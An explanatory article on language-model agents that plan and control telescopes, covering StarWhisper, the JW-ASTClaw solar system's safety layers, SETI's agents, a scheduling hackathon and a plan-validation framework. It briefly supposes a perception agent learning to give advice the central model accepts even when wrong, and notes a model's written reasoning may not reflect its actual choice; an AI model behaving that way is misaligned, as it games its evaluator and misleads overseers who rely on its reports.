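The Blanco network is much narrower than a language model. It turns a fixed set of numbers into scores, so it can't read a message that the camera has a fault or a colleague urgently needs an image of a new supernova. Someone has to change its list of fields. A language model can read the message, check the forecast and the observing log, and pick a tool, without needing an archive of past schedules to copy. But it is slower, it may answer the same question differently each time, and its mistakes are harder to predict.

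### From a request to a command

A tool call usually works like this:

1. The software gives the model a request and a description of each available tool.
2. The model writes a short structured message that names a tool and its settings, such as a site and a date.
3. Ordinary software runs the tool and returns the result as text.
4. The model reads the result, then calls another tool or answers.

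The model therefore doesn't have to work out where a galaxy is in the sky, a task that an earlier model did poorly without tools. In *StarWhisper Telescope*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked a December 2024 version of the Chinese model Qwen for ten galaxies to observe from Beijing on 16 January 2025, each more than 30 degrees above the horizon. Qwen listed famous objects, such as the Andromeda Galaxy. It gave times no more precise than "evening" or "night," and these didn't match the targets' positions well. It also suggested the Virgo Cluster, which is too large for a single image. Newer models would probably do better, but a short conventional program gets the geometry right every time.

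### StarWhisper drafts, astronomers review

The same team built StarWhisper for a survey that looks for exploding stars in galaxies within about 160 million light-years. The survey has ten amateur telescopes at four sites in China, and it has used StarWhisper since October 2024.

An observer types a request to a central agent, which starts one of several fixed workflows. To plan a night, the workflow fills a list for each telescope with galaxies from a catalog or from the previous night's list, taking into account their height in the sky and distance from the Moon. An astronomer reviews the lists before they go to the telescopes. The agent sends the command to start at the end of evening twilight, and a weather station can halt the observations.

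Another program processes the images as they arrive. It subtracts an older image of each galaxy from the new one, and a neural network classifies anything left over as a real object or a false detection. Astronomers then look at the candidates and rule out asteroids and comets. StarWhisper puts galaxies with new objects on the next list and sends a follow-up suggestion to the observatory's chat group. If it finds no record of an object, it recommends reporting it to the Transient Name Server, where astronomers register such discoveries. Astronomers have to take spectra themselves, because StarWhisper has no connection to the 2.16-meter telescope that the survey uses for this.

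A Ph.D. student took 60 to 90 minutes to plan each telescope's observations by hand, while StarWhisper took less than a minute. Its plans also covered more galaxies, 2,500 to 3,000 compared with 2,000 to 2,500, and never listed the same one twice. Any planning program would probably have produced most of that gain, since the language model mainly starts the workflow. But StarWhisper's plans cover less sky in total than the manual ones, because the catalog suits the telescope with the smallest field of view and the others often photograph overlapping areas.

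Wang and colleagues tested the agent itself by putting six routine requests to it again and again, 7,620 times in all. They disabled the commands that start and stop observations, in case the test damaged a telescope. The agent made 4,194 tool calls, of which about 70 percent succeeded:

| Task | Successful calls |
|---|---|
| Making or looking up a plan | 100% |
| Adding new objects, controlling telescopes | 60–70% |
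| Loading a plan onto a telescope | About 30% |

The team attributes the failures mainly to slow network connections, not to the model. But an unattended telescope needs every step to work. If a night takes one plan, one added object and one loading command, and the failures are independent, all three steps work the first time on about 20 percent of nights (1.00 × 0.65 × 0.30). Nine attempts at loading would raise the chance that at least one succeeds from 30 to 96 percent. The gain would be smaller in practice because a slow connection tends to stay slow.

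The domes were an even more basic problem because none of them was automatic. Outside the main observatory, the telescopes typically stand on rooftops rented from villagers, who open and close the domes. When it starts to rain, the agent can stop the exposures but can't close the dome.

By January 2025 the survey had detected nine new objects, most of which other surveys had reported first. The first one identified through StarWhisper was probably a flare star, a star that briefly brightens. The project has since moved to professional equipment. In *AI“仰望星空” 从算数据走向参与观测*, a September report from China's *Science and Technology Daily*, 陆 (2026) says the agents now work with two test instruments for SiTian, a planned array of 1-meter telescopes. They have flagged eight very early supernova candidates, and two led to follow-up observations when the weather allowed. 陆 doesn't say how many of the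 eight were real supernovae.

The team has also built a simulated telescope so the agents can practice without using observing time. After each task, an agent can use the results and experts' comments to plan the next one, and can save methods that worked.

### A solar telescope with six safety layers

In April 2026 a language-model system began working on a solar telescope at Ganyu, on China's east coast. The telescope maps the Sun's magnetic field and monitors it for flares, which can disrupt radio communications on Earth. Its rule-based control program had run for two and a half years, but it could only tell clear weather from cloudy and couldn't respond to a flare.

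Tong, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *JW-ASTClaw*, describe the new system. Three "perception agents" each watch one thing:

- The data-quality agent looks for images spoiled by wind or cloud.
- The cloud agent studies pictures of the whole sky.
- The flare agent finds magnetically active regions on the Sun and monitors them for eruptions.

Each agent uses conventional image analysis to make measurements and a language model to turn them into advice with a confidence score. A central language model, MiniMax M2.7, then weighs the three pieces of advice and chooses what to observe.

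The cloud agent provides information that the Blanco network lacks. It divides a circle around the Sun in the all-sky picture into a core and a ring of eight sectors. It reports the Sun as blocked if more than 60 percent of the core is dark, and as partly blocked if 30 to 60 percent is dark. If the core is less than 20 percent dark but the sky ahead of the Sun is more than 40 percent dark, it reports that cloud is approaching. The system can then make a plan that a report of "clear" or "cloudy" would not have suggested. For example, if a flare seems likely while cloud is approaching, the central model can start rapid imaging, at one exposure every two seconds, and set it to pause when the cloud arrives.

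The perception agents also keep a memory of past advice, in which each entry has a weight, w. When the central model accepts the advice, w rises by 0.1 × (1 − w), and when it rejects the advice, w falls to 0.85 × w. A weight of 0.50 would become 0.55 or 0.425. One risk is that an agent learns to give advice the central model tends to accept, even when the advice is wrong. The team says the memory needs to run longer before it measurably improves the advice.

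Six layers of protection separate the central model from the hardware:

1. The model's instructions limit the subject and format of its replies.
2. The agent software rejects replies in the wrong format.
3. The telescope's older control program checks every command against physical limits.
4. Each of seven subsystems checks its own settings, such as exposure time.
5. Electronic circuits limit voltage, current and timing.
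6. Mechanical stops and thermal fuses protect the equipment.

The last four layers don't depend on the language model, so they still work if its output is nonsense. But they are much better at stopping a dangerous command than a poor one. If the model ordered a slow magnetic scan just as a flare began, every setting could be within its limits, and all six layers would let the command through.

The system also has a series of fallbacks. If the remote language model fails to respond three times in a row, the perception agents switch to plain summaries of their measurements, and a smaller model at the station is meant to take over the decisions. If that fails too, the system goes back to the old rules, and then to a human observer. Tong and colleagues argue that the telescope can therefore never do worse than it did under the old program. That is true only when the model stops working, because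 a model that responds promptly with bad choices doesn't trigger the fallbacks.

### What the solar tests covered

For most of the validation, the team replayed archived data from before the deployment:

| Part of the system | Test material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud agent | Ten dates in four seasons | Found every blockage by cloud, with no false alarms |
| Wind detection in magnetic maps | 176 images | Flagged 29, consistent with manual inspection |
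| Active regions | Ten dates in 2025 | Found 102; the U.S. agency NOAA had listed 100 |
| Typed commands | Cases covering all seven subsystems | Carried out every command correctly |

The active-region result is weaker than it looks, because a program that missed 20 real regions and added 22 false ones would also have reported 102. The team checked positions on the four dates when its count matched NOAA's exactly. For the 12 regions it compared, the average offset was about 8 percent of the Sun's radius, which the team considers good enough for operations.

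There is less evidence from the working telescope. The team took new images on a cloudy day in April to test whether the system could detect cloud damage, and measured a delay of less than five seconds between typing a command and its execution. The team doesn't report a flare that the system caught live, how many hours the system has controlled the telescope, or a comparison with the old program under the same conditions. The team tested the programs that supply the central model with information and the program that carries out its commands, but not the quality of the model's decisions.

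The tests also relied on a secured link to the remote model, which the team allowed only for the trial because the telescope's network is normally cut off from the outside. For regular use, the team plans to run a smaller model, Qwen3.6-27B, at the station. The station doesn't yet have the graphics hardware for this, so nobody has compared the two models. The system also hasn't been tested in heavy snow or dust storms.

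### One request at the Allen Telescope Array

The Allen Telescope Array is a group of 42 radio dishes in Northern California, which the SETI Institute uses to look for signals from other civilizations. Porter (2026) reports in *Things That Go Beep in the Night* that AI agents can now operate it from a single plain-language request. An agent can steer the dishes, calibrate the instrument, correct errors in the data and plot the result. A program called Nexus gives the agents an up-to-date record of the equipment and lets researchers rewrite parts of the signal processing by typing what they want. Rewriting the processing this way requires care in a search for unknown signals, because a faulty filter could erase a real signal or create a false one.

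This account comes from a vendor, since Porter writes for NVIDIA, which supplies the array's chips and software. Porter also claims that agents do in hours what takes people weeks or years, but gives no timing test to support this. *AI agents now steer SETI's telescope hunt for alien signals* (Rojas, 2026), a news report, largely repeats the announcement and adds that the system hasn't reported any alien signal.

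The SETI Institute's own statements support a weaker claim. In *SETI Institute Accelerates the Search for Life Beyond Earth* (2025), the institute announced that it would use NVIDIA hardware to process and interpret signals at the telescope. In NVIDIA's announcement, Andrew Siemion, who holds a chair at the institute, welcomes "our new agentic observatories" but does not say how well they work.

Porter says the new system has proven itself with the first real-time detection of a pulsar by AI. The pulsar, a rapidly spinning remnant of a dead star, is in the Crab Nebula. But an earlier NVIDIA page describes a SETI Institute team using a purpose-built neural network and the same dishes to identify radio signals from a pulsar in the same nebula. In either case, recognizing a pulsar tests signal detection, not an agent's ability to run an observatory.

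The best-documented speed gain also comes from a detector. Breakthrough Listen's *Revolutionary AI System Achieves 600× Speed Breakthrough* describes an AI system at the array that finds fast radio bursts, flashes lasting a few thousandths of a second. A peer-reviewed journal published the method. The system searches the incoming data but doesn't decide where to point the array.

Such a detector is worth connecting to an agent because a person might see its alerts too late. According to Porter, the new equipment can handle 2.4 terabits per second, or about a petabyte an hour, enough to fill dozens of large hard drives. At a May lecture, Adam Thompson of NVIDIA explained that sending all of the raw data elsewhere is impossible, so computers at the telescope have to discard most of it at once, according to the minutes, PSW Science's *The 2,536th Meeting of the Society* (2026). If the computers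 find something odd, an agent can immediately keep the dishes on the source.

An audience member asked about models that degrade when they train on AI-generated data. Thompson said he didn't have the experience to discuss what happens when AI goes wrong. Neither Porter nor Rojas reports how often the agents misunderstand a request, or which of their actions need a person's approval.

### What 102 teams built

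A competition in October 2026 gave better evidence of how well language models schedule observations, although only in simulation. *The Agentic Observer Hackathon* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) ranked systems from 102 teams on four simulated surveys that the teams hadn't seen. Each survey lasted 128 to 214 nights and had about 30,000 stars, galaxies and quasars to observe. A system had to choose where to point, which targets to observe together and how long to expose. It also had to deal with weather, urgent requests, equipment faults and, in one survey, the loss of earlier data.

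The score combined these goals:

score = science value − 50 × (missed required targets) − 200 × (1 − J) + rewards for requests and fault reports

About 5 percent of the targets were required. J measures how evenly a system completed different strips of sky, with 1 as the best value. If there were two strips, and a system finished all of one and half of the other, J would be (1 + 0.5)² / (2 × (1² + 0.5²)), or 0.9. The system would lose 20 points, less than half the penalty for missing one required target.

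A correct fault report earned 100 points and led to a repair. The first two false reports carried no penalty, and each further one deducted 150 points until the next correct report.

| System | Final score |
|---|---|
| Pleiades, first place | 33,576 |
| starwing, second place | 33,051 |
| MiXingJiao, third place | 32,599 |
| Organizers' stronger baseline | 27,101 |
| Median team | 27,047 |
| Organizers' simpler baseline | 24,134 |

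The winner had the highest score on all four surveys and finished 24 percent above the stronger baseline. Forty-six teams beat that baseline. The second-place score is inflated because the organizers counted that team's three best runs on each survey, while nearly every other team had only three counted runs. Rankings in the middle of the table are also uncertain. When the organizers resampled the runs, a typical team ranked between 31st and 60th could move by about 20 places.

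The six leading teams all used language models alongside numerical planners, and none let a language model plan exposures by itself. They checked the model's output with ordinary code and had rules to fall back on. In the winning system, the language model helped select a strategy, while a search program picked the exposures. The second-place team calculated the value of observing time over the whole season, required each exposure to be worth more than the time it used, and had a language model help with weekly plans. The third-place team used its model to turn the observatory's written logs into facts that other code could check.

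To be eligible for an award, a team had to use a language model in at least two stages, so the leading teams' use of them does not show that the models helped.

### When reading the log helped

To test directly how much the language models contributed, the organizers ran the 27 best systems on new tasks, with and without access to a language model. They ran each version only once, so small differences could be due to chance.

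In the first task, a log in three languages contained notices of guide camera failures, along with rumors, corrections and unrelated messages. Access to a model raised the median score by about 3,400 points. Three systems gained 64,000 to 72,000 points because they correctly reported 69 to 86 faults with a model and at most four without one. The top six still scored 26,000 to 33,000 without a model, because the failures spoiled the exposures so badly that their numerical programs could detect the problem without reading the log.

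The other two tasks seemed better suited to a language model. In the first, a brief service cut the instrument's throughput by 15 percent, but harmless self-tests had the same effect, so a system had to read the log to tell them apart. In the second, engineers revised, postponed or withdrew their notices. Reading the messages correctly was worth about 8,700 points in the first task and 8,900 in the second, but the median change with model access was only +400 and −100, respectively. Most systems reported few of the announced services in either task.

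The organizers also changed the surveys themselves and used a rank correlation to measure how much each change reordered the teams. A correlation of 1 means the order stayed the same, and 0 means the old and new orders are unrelated. The correlation was 0.85 with a different climate and 0.87 with a larger survey and more disruptions. It fell to 0.38 when they changed the scientific priorities and scoring rules. That version more than doubled the share of required targets, multiplied the penalty for missing one by five, and penalized every false fault report.

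Every system in this test received the new rules and could use a language model, but some still fell far down the ranking. Those that fell furthest also had large penalties for missing required targets. Besides reading a new priority, a system needs a planner that can act on it when choosing exposures.

The simulation also left out some of the hardest parts of scheduling the Blanco. Slews took no time and there were no filters to choose, so the winning system might not do well on the Blanco without major changes.

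### Checking a plan before the telescope moves

A language model can also propose an observation that is impossible. It might invent a target, use a visibility window that has expired, or forget that a camera is out of service. Xiao and Wang (2026), in *A Multi-Level Validation and Traceability Framework for AI-Generated Telescope Scheduling Decisions*, built a set of checks for this. Ordinary code compares each proposal with the observatory's records at five levels:

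- whether the weather and instruments allow the observation;
- whether the filter, time window and other settings make astronomical sense;
- whether the numbers are right, such as the angle between two targets, which the code recalculates;
- whether the targets and instrument states the model mentions are in the database;
- whether its description matches the data, so that "frequent interference" needs more than one recorded case.

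The model also has to break its explanation into small steps, each of which pairs a conclusion with the data behind it. Suppose it proposes interrupting the current observation for target T:

| Step | Data | Conclusion | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Priority list | T is more urgent than the current target | – |
| 2 | Visibility window | The telescope can observe T until 3:10 | – |
| 3 | Instrument status | The camera is available | – |
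| 4 | Steps 1 to 3 | Switch to T | 1, 2 and 3 |

If the database shows the window closed at 2:50, step 2 fails, which makes step 4 fail too. The software blocks the proposal and sends the model an error message identifying the faulty field, so it can try again. An astronomer can later trace a bad decision to the step that caused it.

Xiao and Wang tested the scheme on 360 scheduling cases based on past alerts from the Zwicky Transient Facility. For each case, a separate set of rules defined which choices were possible and which were acceptable, meaning that they respected priorities and weren't clearly worse than another option:

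| Scheduler | Possible | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 alone | 69% | 53% |
| Qwen3 with impossible plans blocked | 100% | 68% |
| The same, with error messages and another try | 100% | 93% |
| The same, with checks on the reasoning steps | 100% | 94% |
| Greedy program | 100% | 77% |
| Integer programming | 100% | 100% |

Blocking impossible plans made the system safe to run, but nearly a third of its choices were still unacceptable. The error messages helped most, because they gave the model the information it needed to correct itself. The gains were largest in the hardest cases, when several urgent alerts competed. In those cases, Qwen3 alone made an acceptable choice 5 percent of the time, and the full scheme raised this to 73 percent.

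The checks on the reasoning steps added less than two percentage points, so their main value is in tracing errors. But Xiao and Wang warn that valid steps don't prove the final decision is right. The written explanation may also differ from what led the model to its choice.

A similar approach is under development for the Cherenkov Telescope Array, a gamma-ray observatory. *Domain-Specific Agents for Cherenkov Telescope Array Control Software and Gamma-Ray Data Analysis* (Kostunin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes combining language models with automated validation and repeated correction to make the models' output more reliable.

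### Why not use the older method?

The last row of that table gives reason to doubt the whole approach. Integer programming, which Las Cumbres has used since 2014, made an acceptable choice every time. Its reported running time was 0.024 seconds, compared with 184 seconds for Qwen3 with all the checks. If an observatory can write down all its rules and priorities, a language model adds little to the choice of target.

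The comparison favors the older method in two ways. First, the test cases came with clean data and explicit rules, which are ideal for integer programming. Second, Xiao and Wang used a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 on a consumer graphics card, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest models available in late 2026. They plan to test more capable models. They think language models are most useful when information is messy or incomplete, as long as independent software checks the result.

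Xiao and Wang cite a 2025 warning by Trotta that indiscriminate use of AI could threaten the foundations of academic research. At the May lecture, the astrophysicist Michael Garrett said AI had made him much more productive, but he was "a little worried" about students who rely on it and wondered whether they would become deeply familiar with data. An observer who has never planned a night by hand may also judge StarWhisper's plans poorly.

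Xiao and Wang wrote that doubts about reliability had kept language models from being widely used in demanding operations. The deployments of StarWhisper and JW-ASTClaw show that some observatories no longer see those doubts as a reason to wait. But neither deployment shows that the doubts were mistaken, because StarWhisper's published test was run with the most dangerous commands disabled, and JW-ASTClaw's didn't measure the central model's decisions.

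The hackathon suggests a more modest use for language models. An astronomer could explain a new priority in a sentence, and the model could translate it into weights or penalties for a conventional planner. The model would then not have to choose exposures every two minutes, and someone could check a handful of numbers before the night began. The check would matter because the planner would apply any penalty it was given, even a wrong one.
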